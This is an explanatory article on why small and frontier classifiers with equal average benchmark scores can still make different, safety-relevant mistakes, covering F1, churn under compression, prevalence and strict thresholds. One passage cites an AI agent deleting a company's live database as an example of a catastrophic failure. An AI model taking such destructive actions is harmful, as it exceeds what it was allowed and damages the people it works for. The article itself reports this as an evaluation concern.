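# Why equal average benchmark scores can hide safety-relevant failures

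## What does it mean to say a small model matches a frontier model?

A parity claim states that one AI model performs as well as another on a task. Developers often make such claims about classification, which means sorting inputs into categories, such as spam or not spam, or a threat or a joke. They usually compare a small model with a frontier model. A small model here is one cheap enough to run at high volume or small enough to run on one processor, with from under a billion to roughly 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at the time of the comparison. The evidence is usually an aggregate score, a single number that averages results over many test items, categories or benchmarks.

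Equal benchmark scores matter for safety because many classifiers work as filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content about biology or self-harm for a larger model to review. The larger model never reviews content that the small classifier misses.

### From a score to a decision

A yes/no classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1 and flags a case when the score passes a chosen threshold. For example, Shieldstral, a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, takes a piece of content and a question about it, such as whether the content promotes violence (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, *Shieldstral*, 2026). The score is e^y / (e^y + e^n), where y and n are the model's raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no", and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes.

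Set against the correct label, a yes/no decision has four possible outcomes. Take an invented test of 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 (false positives, or false alarms) | 860 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

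Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, 940 of 1,000, or 94%, but a program that flagged nothing would still get 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

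F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Using the counts in the table, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, which gives 160/220, or 0.73. Misses and false alarms affect this formula only through their total.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose we run the same classifier on traffic in which 10 of every 1,000 messages are harmful, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It catches 8 of the 10 and raises about 44 false alarms, so precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26.

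Something similar happens with real data. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. One set contained posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled, and the annotators judged 83.7% of them harmful. On this set, gemma4, an open model with 31 billion parameters (a little above the small range), tied the frontier model gemini3.5 at an F1 of 0.92, but flagging every post would score 0.91. On randomly drawn posts, 2.7% of them harmful, gemma4 scored 0.52 and gemini3.5 scored 0.60. Their recall was still equal, at 0.67, but gemma4 raised more false alarms. Shieldstral's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.13 because, although it caught nearly all the harmful posts in both sets, it also flagged about a third of the random ones. The recall figures are rough because the random set had only about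 27 harmful posts, but the drop in Shieldstral's precision, from 0.85 to 0.07, is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

All these figures are for one threshold. A lower threshold might catch 95 of the 100 harmful messages in the table but wrongly flag 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the table shows one point on it. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and it can't be computed for a model that returns only a verdict and no score.

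### What the average is taken over

With several categories, F1 also depends on the averaging method. *Micro* averaging pools all the items before computing F1. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label, so frequent categories dominate it. *Macro* averaging computes F1 for each category and takes the unweighted mean, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

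In the table above, F1 is 0.73 for the harmful category and 0.97 for the harmless one. Macro F1 is 0.85 and micro F1 is 0.94, so the same 60 errors can be reported as 0.73, 0.85 or 0.94. Macro averaging keeps common categories from outweighing rare ones, but as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes, macro F1 does not depend on how a category's errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

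Any such score is also an estimate from a finite sample. For items marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The table's accuracy of 94% has a standard error of 0.75 points, so its interval is about 92.5% to 95.5%. Recall is measured on only the 100 harmful messages, so its standard error is 4 points and its interval is 72% to 88%. Even that interval is optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

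When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends computing the difference in their scores item by item, because the models tend to fail on the same hard items and that shared variation cancels out. If items come in related groups, such as one question in many languages, the simple formula can give a standard error that is far too small. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected standard error was about three times as large.

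A standard error also covers less than readers may suppose. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The simple standard error applies to the wider set, but it doesn't account for differences between the benchmark and real traffic.

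### Three claims and what each compares

Airbnb screens content for violations of its pricing and payment transparency policy before the content goes live. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha tested the classifier that does this on 10,000 weighted examples held out from training. (Some examples count for more than others, which usually makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.) The classifier is built on Gemma4-E2B, a model with 2 billion effective parameters. Off the shelf, the model had an F1 of 0.563. Further training on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples raised this to 0.902, on a par with the best proprietary models. The proprietary models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

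The test gave the large models a fair chance to benefit from a longer prompt. Replacing the standard prompt of about 400 words with one of 2,700 words raised the proprietary generative models' scores by one to three points, but they still only roughly matched the small model. The test was uneven in how it set thresholds. For models that return a score, Gibson and Elmalaha tried a range of thresholds and reported the best F1. Most proprietary models return only true or false, so their F1 depended on the mix of misses and false alarms that the prompt happened to produce. Gibson and Elmalaha report that accuracy ranks the models almost identically, so the choice of metric is unlikely to have created the result.

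OpenAI's claim concerns gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text violates it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller, and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, then a frontier model. Only the 20-billion-parameter version counts as small here. Each text comes with several policies, and a model gets credit only if it is right on all of them, so one wrong label on a text counts the same as five. A model that was right 92% of the time on each of ten independent policies would score about 43%.

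OpenAI gives no test size or error bars for this internal test. That hardly matters for the 120b model, whose 3.1-point lead would be statistically significant at the 95% level with about 2,000 items per model. The 20b model's 0.4-point lead would need roughly 118,000 items per model, or half that if the comparison were paired and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, so "matches" is a safer description than "beats". On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking led instead, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.3% and 79.9% for the two safeguard models.

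Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* compares Shieldstral with "open guard models up to 7× its size". Guard models are built to classify content for safety. Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral has an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, level with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The benchmarks range from 100 items to more than 42,000. All ten baselines are guard models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model, so the comparison does not show that Shieldstral matches one.

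Shieldstral ties gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in average F1 over public benchmarks, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b narrowly beat gpt-5-thinking in exact-match accuracy on a private test. Without a direct comparison between Shieldstral and gpt-5-thinking, these two results don't show that Shieldstral matches the frontier, because they come from different tests and metrics. Parity on one test does not carry over to another, as the ToxicChat result shows for gpt-oss-safeguard.

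Whether a small model matches the frontier also depends on which frontier model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models that detect anxiety in social media posts. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 after training on the task, while GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 without task training. If GPT-5.6-luna had been the only large model tested, the results would have suggested that the small model matches the frontier, even though it scored 0.034 below Claude Sonnet 5.

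### Why specialised training can make parity real

The claims can still be true, because a small model can catch up on a narrow task. A platform's policy is partly a set of local conventions about borderline cases, and thousands of labelled examples can convey those conventions better than a page of instructions. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy at all and infers the boundary from similarities and differences among labelled examples. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

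A small model that matches a frontier model on a task does so almost entirely because it was trained for that task. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of text classification without task training, reports an average F1 of 0.36 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.66 for one with 8 billion. Shieldstral's 3-billion-parameter base model, before any safety training, never flagged a violation on a validation set of fine-grained harm categories. Training on public safety data raised its F1 on that set to 61.1%, and synthetic examples that contrast similar categories raised it to 84.4%.

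Tuned small models can also beat frontier models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people, places or things in a text are connected. A tuned model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.821 over seven datasets, against 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It led on all seven, and no model in that comparison had worked examples in its prompt. The margins were smaller in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), where a tuned 3-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.6, which had five examples in its prompt, by 3.7 and 3.3 points on two test sets. Those sets held 400 and 533 items, few enough that sampling noise could account for much of the lead.

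*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) goes further and reports a negative relationship between size and performance on a political-science task. That claim is too strong, because the small models at the top of its ranking were trained on the task and the large models were not. The paper is more persuasive in its explanation that most of a large model's broad knowledge goes unused on a focused task with well-defined categories. An average over mostly ordinary cases can hardly show how far that holds for the unusual cases that do need broad knowledge.

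### Errors that cost more than others

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes standard accuracy metrics for treating all failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) as equivalent. Some of these failures are harmless, such as returning a result in the wrong format, while others are catastrophic, such as deleting a company's live database.

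A safety-relevant failure is an error that does much more harm than a typical error on the same task. Whether that error is a miss or a false alarm depends on the task. For a filter that looks for signs of suicidal intent, the more harmful error will usually be a miss. In Airbnb's test, false alarms are harmful because they block legitimate content. Harm can also vary widely among errors in the same cell of the table. Of the 20 harmful messages that the invented classifier let through, 19 might be crude insults and one a credible threat to kill someone, but the error count weights them all equally.

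Suppose a frontier model also scores 0.73 on the same 1,000-message test. The equal scores mean that the two models have a similar overall balance of correct flags and errors on these messages. We can't tell from the scores whether the frontier model also missed the death threat.

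## Can two models with the same score make different mistakes?

They can. Suppose two models answer the same test. Let *b* be the share of items that only the first model gets right, and let *h* be the share that only the second gets right. The letters stand for "broke" and "healed", as if the second model were replacing the first. The second model's accuracy is higher by *h* − *b*. Churn, the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right, is *h* + *b*. If *b* and *h* are equal, the scores tie, whether both shares are 0.1% or 10%.

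Accuracy limits churn. If two models are each 95% accurate, churn is zero if they fail on the same items and 10% if they have no failures in common. If their errors were unrelated, churn would be about 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The classifier in the invented test of 1,000 messages made 60 errors. A second classifier could have the same four counts, and so the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and still differ from the first on 120 messages, 40 of them harmful.

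Churn can be much higher on hard tests. On OpenAI's multi-policy test, gpt-5-thinking and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard both scored about 43%, which would allow churn of up to 87%. Real models share many errors, so the true figure is surely lower, but we can't work out how much lower from the two scores.

### Compressed copies of the same model

The most detailed measurements of these differences come from compressed models. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each of a model's parameters with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Pruning, another form, sets some parameters to zero. A compressed copy is made from the trained original, so one would expect the two to make nearly the same mistakes.

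Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested that expectation with six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They called these switches "flips", and their flip rate is the same quantity as churn. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per parameter, left nearly all answers unchanged. Larger models flipped fewer answers, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still flipped 3% to 8% of them at 4 bits.

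In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) looked for the same effect in public test records. Each of the 1,707 comparisons is between a compressed model and its original on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median churn was 12%. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but only 17 of those had no churn, and the median churn across all 145 was 7.2%.

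In the most extreme of the 145 cases, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 198 exam questions on one subject. Compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, or 17.17% each way, so a third of the results changed while the score stayed the same. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely on a test that small. The case also comes from copies that hobbyists made of 2023-era models, where median churn was 13.7%, compared with 4.8% for one vendor's later releases. The records are not a random sample either, since a pair appears only if someone chose to test both versions. The 7.2% median is the better guide to what an identical score can hide, though it applies only to compression.

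Two compressed copies of the same model can also make different mistakes. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two 4-bit methods and gave both copies the same 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the first copy and 8.54% only by the second. Together, these disagreements covered 17.66% of the problems, about 30 times the gap in scores. This was the largest ratio among eight such comparisons, and the median was 12.7.

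The effect is just as visible in models built for classification. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two "decision models" from the company Cloudflare, which choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 intents a bank customer's message expresses. They compared each compressed version with its original on 31,275 public questions:

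| Model and compression | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9 billion parameters, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 27 billion parameters, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27 billion parameters, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
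| 27 billion parameters, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

In the fourth row, 436 decisions got worse, but the total number of right answers fell by only six. The changes from one wrong answer to another affect neither accuracy nor churn, though they may matter to a user whose message goes to a different wrong department.

Some of these changes could come from the computing environment. To test this, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted servers, swapped the software that runs the model, changed how many requests it handles at once and switched low-level code, without altering the parameters. These steps changed between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. The 4-bit versions changed 3.5% to 5.8% of the same decisions, well above that range. The mildest 8-bit version changed about 1%, which is hard to tell apart from the effect of the restart that changed the most decisions.

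### Which answers change

The close balance between the two directions is surprising. On a question with four options, random changes should spoil right answers more often than they correct wrong ones, since only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to how confident the model is in its answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small gaps are easier to overturn, and one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. More than a third of the changed wrong answers became right. In a yes/no task, every changed wrong answer becomes right, so fewer of them are needed to balance the right answers that become wrong.

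Most changed answers are therefore ones the original model was unsure about. For the 27-billion-parameter decision model in the fourth row of the table, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of questions, and these questions accounted for 89% of the changed answers. But the other 4-bit version changed 28 of the 19,233 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence.

Models are often uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compared the decisions of Laya, a text classifier with 421 million parameters, before and after shrinking it by rounding its parameters to 4 bits. The rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on 1,221 items that resembled Laya's training data, and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks, which were unlike anything in that data. Of the 171 changes on the benchmark questions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from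 wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Noise does not explain these changes. When Khan and Tiwari reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders, none of its 2,294 decisions changed, though they used only one processor and one software engine, and other set-ups may be noisier. The model's uncertainty explains much more. It typically gave its top option about 300 times the probability of the runner-up on the familiar items, but only about twice the probability on the benchmark questions.

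The benchmark questions are an extreme case, because the uncompressed model got only 37% of them right, and guessing would get about 25%. A less extreme test used 273 items that resembled the model's training data but had answer options new to it. The 4-bit rounding changed 10.6% of decisions on these items. However, decisions on them changed at least as often as decisions on the familiar items in only 17 of 35 compression settings. Both sets of items were also synthetic, with labels from other language models, so the size of the effect on real traffic is unknown.

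Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 copies of a classifier at each level of pruning and compared their most common answer for each image with that of 30 unpruned copies. Removing 30% of the parameters lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a test of photographs in 1,000 categories, only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but it changed the most common answer for 1,819 of about 50,000 images. Removing 90% changed the answer for 5,136 images, but accuracy also fell noticeably, to 72.60%.

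The images whose answers changed were unusual. Eighty-five people inspected a sample of them alongside unaffected images and judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones. They found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones. Even the unpruned classifier got only about 40% of the affected images right.

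Part of this is probably chance. Just storing the parameters in a 16-bit format changed the most common answer for 2,019 images, more than the lightest pruning did, while accuracy stayed at 76.65%. Many of the affected images are probably borderline cases that any newly trained set of models would classify differently.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) removed 95% of the parameters from a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 50% for men and by 6% for everyone else. They link this gap to the scarcity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training photographs. The false-alarm rate for men started at 0.93%, so the 50% rise was less than half a percentage point. The miss rate rose by 8% for men and 40% for everyone else, so compression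 affected the groups unevenly but did not affect men more on every measure.

### Why rare cases might go first

Accuracy on unusual cases may be fragile because it depends on memorization. Many datasets consist of a few common types of example and a long tail of rare ones, some of which appear only once. A model can learn the common types from general patterns, but it can hardly learn a type that appears once except by memorizing that example. If this explanation is right, a model with less capacity loses accuracy on the rare types first, and its average score barely drops because each of those types is so rare.

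Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the memorization part of this account. They define how strongly a model memorizes a training example as the probability that it gives the example's label after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. A difference near zero means the other examples were enough to predict the label.

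Retraining a model once for every omitted example would take too much computation. Researchers instead trained 2,000 ImageNet classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, and estimated each image's memorization score by comparing the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of training images scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

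They then looked for test images where training on a particular memorized image raised the model's chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,462, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. This is good evidence that accuracy on a small part of the test set depends on isolated training examples. A model could get all 1,462 images wrong and its score would drop by less than 3 points, which a small gain on common cases would offset.

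The claim that small models lose these cases first is an inference, because Feldman and Zhang removed training examples rather than parameters, and they worked with images. The results for Laya fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a simpler one, that any disturbance changes a model's close decisions, whether or not the model memorized anything.

### Models trained separately

Most parity claims involve small models with their own architecture and training data, so a compressed copy is a poor stand-in for them. Two models that differ in these ways could share far fewer errors than a model and its compressed copy do.

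Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured how much the errors of separately trained models overlap. For each pair of models, they divided the number of texts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong, so 1 means the two models got exactly the same texts wrong and 0 means they had no errors in common. They compared large language models, including GPT-5.5 and models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on each task.

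On tweets labelled civil or uncivil, the large models' errors had an average overlap of 0.52 with one another but 0.24 with RoBERTa's. On a second task, deciding whether a text expresses a threat, the figures were 0.63 and 0.27. Unrelated errors would overlap by about 0.13 on the first task and 0.12 on the second, so RoBERTa's overlap with the large models was closer to that level than to the large models' overlap with one another. All five large models misclassified the same 298 tweets, about 10% of the total, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right.

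We can estimate churn from these overlaps. If two models have the same error rate e and an overlap J, churn is 2e(1 − J)/(1 + J). The chance overlap of 0.13 on the tweets corresponds to an error rate of about 23%. At that rate, an overlap of 0.52 gives churn of about 15%, and an overlap of 0.24 gives about 28%. These estimates are for hypothetical pairs with equal scores, since Timoneda and Vallejo Vera did not match their models on accuracy. Still, they suggest that a small task-trained model and a large general one may differ more than two large models do, and much more than a model and its compressed copy.

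The specialised training that lets RoBERTa match the large models' scores is probably also why it makes different mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that the large models interpret the categories similarly because they learned from similar data, while RoBERTa learns the category boundaries from the labelled examples. On the threat task, RoBERTa missed 26% of the texts in the "yes" category, while the best large model missed 54%. In the "unclear" category, which had only 120 texts, RoBERTa missed 82% and the large model missed 52%.

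Size and accuracy seem to matter too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, between models of similar size, and above all between models that were both accurate. A small model and a frontier model will often meet none of these conditions. This measure is of little use for filters, though, because two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question always agree. It also leaves out the items that only one model gets wrong, which make up churn.

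Errors are also correlated among small models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on numerical estimates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) shows that overlap can vary widely between pairs, with a measure of shared wrong answers on hard science questions ranging from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models. None of these studies reports churn for a small and a frontier model with equal scores, so anyone who relies on such a tie has to measure churn for that pair.

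### How much churn matters

Churn overstates the real difference between two models if the test gives inconsistent results. Singh kept one small model fixed and varied only the test settings, such as the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text. Depending on the setting, this changed between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many results as compression did. The study was exploratory and covered a single model, but it is reason enough to test both models under identical settings and to run each one twice to see how often its results change.

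Wrong labels cause a different problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets, which found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. At that rate, most of the apparent errors of a 95%-accurate model could be errors in the labels. When two models disagree in a yes/no task, a wrong label credits the wrong model, although it does not create the disagreement. An answer counted as a new error is then actually a correction.

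Even a genuine change in a model's answers may be harmless. In one test of requests to a virtual assistant, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 4-bit compression changed 2.0% to 2.6% of the smaller decision model's answers on requests the assistant couldn't handle, compared with 0.2% on ordinary ones. The changes went in both directions, and the model identified about as many of the out-of-scope requests as before.

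Churn, like any error count, doesn't measure harm, so someone has to read the items on which the models disagree. This is often feasible, since two models that each score 95% on a 10,000-item test can disagree on at most 1,000 items. Hooker and colleagues (2020) recommend a similar check for compressed models, in which a person reviews the cases where the original and compressed versions disagree most. In a yes/no task, this also works on unlabelled traffic, because whenever two models disagree, one of them is wrong. Reviewing disagreements can't reveal errors that the models share, and in the tweet data all six models misclassified the same 116 tweets.

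## Does an equal score mean equally many dangerous misses?

One model can miss several times as many harmful cases as another with the same F1 score. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so swapping P and R doesn't change F1.

In the Airbnb benchmark, Gibson and Elmalaha measured a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which gives an F1 of 0.88. The second row below shows an invented model with precision and recall swapped. Both rows assume 1,000 true violations.

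| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 40 | about 211 |
| Invented model | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 180 | about 34 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has 82% precision, so its 960 correct flags imply about 1,171 flags in total, of which 211 are false alarms. The invented model misses 4.5 times as many violations. Airbnb might still prefer that model because the company wants to avoid false alarms, but the model would be a poor choice for detecting death threats.

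F1 does limit the miss rate. Because precision can't exceed 1, a model with an F1 of F has a recall of at least F/(2 − F). For an F1 of 0.88, recall is at least 0.79, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 21%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls F1 a "reliable indicator" of whether safety judgments are correct. That description is hard to accept for misses, given such a wide range. *TRACE* also measures the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

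The same uncertainty affects Airbnb's own small model. In their text, Gibson and Elmalaha report an F1 of 0.902 for it but no precision or recall. That F1 is possible with any recall from about 0.82 to 1, so out of 1,000 violations the model could miss anywhere from none to 178.

The 0.902 is also the small model's F1 at its best threshold, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol has no threshold to set. Airbnb can raise its small model's threshold to avoid false alarms or lower it to catch more violations, but it would have to rewrite the prompt to change GPT-6.1 Sol's mix of errors. That control is an advantage, but it also means the two models may tie in F1 at a threshold Airbnb has no reason to use.

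### Perfect recall is easy to get

Reporting recall alone doesn't solve the problem, since a program that flags everything has perfect recall. Fort encountered this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026. He had shown several models operating-system code with a known security flaw, and all of them spotted it. A reader then pointed out that one, gpt-oss-20b, also reported a flaw in the repaired version.

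Fort ran six models three times each on the vulnerable code and three times each on the repaired code. All 18 runs on the vulnerable code flagged it, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Gpt-oss-120b accepted the repair every time, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never accepted it. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than gpt-oss-120b.

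This is a tiny sample, with one flaw and three runs per model, and Fort thinks the prompt may have biased the models towards finding something. He also has a commercial interest, because he founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing such flaws. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself, and the need to filter out false alarms supports that argument.

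Still, the perfect score on vulnerable code did not distinguish a model that always accepted the repair from three that never did. The repaired code doesn't give a stable ranking of the models either. On another piece of code, which looked unsafe but wasn't, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer and gpt-oss-120b the wrong one.

### When harmful cases are rare

False alarms matter more as harmful cases get rarer. Suppose a classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and one message in 10,000 is harmful. A million messages then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct. If one message in 100 were harmful, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

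*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) makes this point about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in real traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. The study therefore reports recall at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is too high if attacks are rare enough. With one attack in 10,000 prompts, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for half of its flags to be right.

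When violations become rarer, F1 can also start to favour the model that misses more of them, even if the two models were tied. Suppose the test behind the first table contained 9,000 permitted items alongside the 1,000 violations. GPT-6.1 Sol's false-alarm rate would be 2.3% and the invented model's 0.4%. If both kept the same error rates on a million items, of which 1,000 were violations, GPT-6.1 Sol would still miss 40 and the invented model 180, but their false alarms would rise to about 23,400 and 3,800. Their F1 scores, which were equal, would fall to 0.08 and 0.29. F1 would then favour the invented model, although it misses 140 more violations.

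That might be the right choice if a person has to read every flagged item. But if a flag only sends the item to a larger model for a second check, 23,400 false alarms in a million items may be acceptable.

### Why AUROC can hide the difference

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but a filter limited to a 1% false-alarm rate uses only a hundredth of that range. Suppose that, at every false-alarm rate below 1%, one model catches 80% of harmful messages and another catches 10%. This gap adds only 0.007 to the first model's AUROC. The two models tie if the second catches an average of about 0.7 percentage points more over the rest of the range.

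Something close to this happens with real classifiers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared the same models with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy and generally AUROC. But at the default threshold, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters that used reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts on average and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold was tightened to allow at most 1% false alarms, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

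Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. When wrong answers have scores as extreme as right ones, no threshold can separate them.

The effect isn't universal. On a set of questions about Covid, a 32-billion-parameter model had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. These comparisons are between two ways of running the same model, so they don't show whether small models do worse than large ones at strict thresholds. But they are a reason to check, because a change that improved the average made the classifier worse at the thresholds a filter would use.

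A developer might ask a verdict-only model how confident it is and set a threshold on the answer. Chegini and colleagues tested this with the same 32-billion-parameter model. At a 1% false-alarm rate and without reasoning, stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0%, compared with 30.6% for scores taken from the model's output probabilities. With reasoning, recall was 15.5% and 16.8%, respectively. On several datasets, stated confidence gave zero recall, probably because the model used only a few distinct confidence values, which are too coarse for a strict threshold.

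Detection at a fixed threshold can also be much less stable than AUROC. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that look inside a model for signs of a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety rules. In the clearest case, the detection rate for one type of attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector's reference examples, while overall AUROC stayed fairly steady.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can also raise an unworkable number of false alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At the threshold that catches 90% of the unusual frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, even on footage from the dataset the detectors were calibrated on. At 10 frames a second, an hour has only 36,000 frames. The count somewhat overstates the reviewer's workload, because a reviewer could dismiss a run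 of neighbouring frames together.

### Putting a price on errors

Comparing models that make different kinds of error requires some view of what each error costs. The expected cost per case is

π × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × C_alarm

where π is the prevalence, C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Only the ratio of the two costs affects which model comes out ahead. In the first table, GPT-6.1 Sol avoids 140 misses at the price of 177 extra false alarms. It is the better model if a miss costs more than about 1.26 false alarms, and the invented model is better if a miss costs less.

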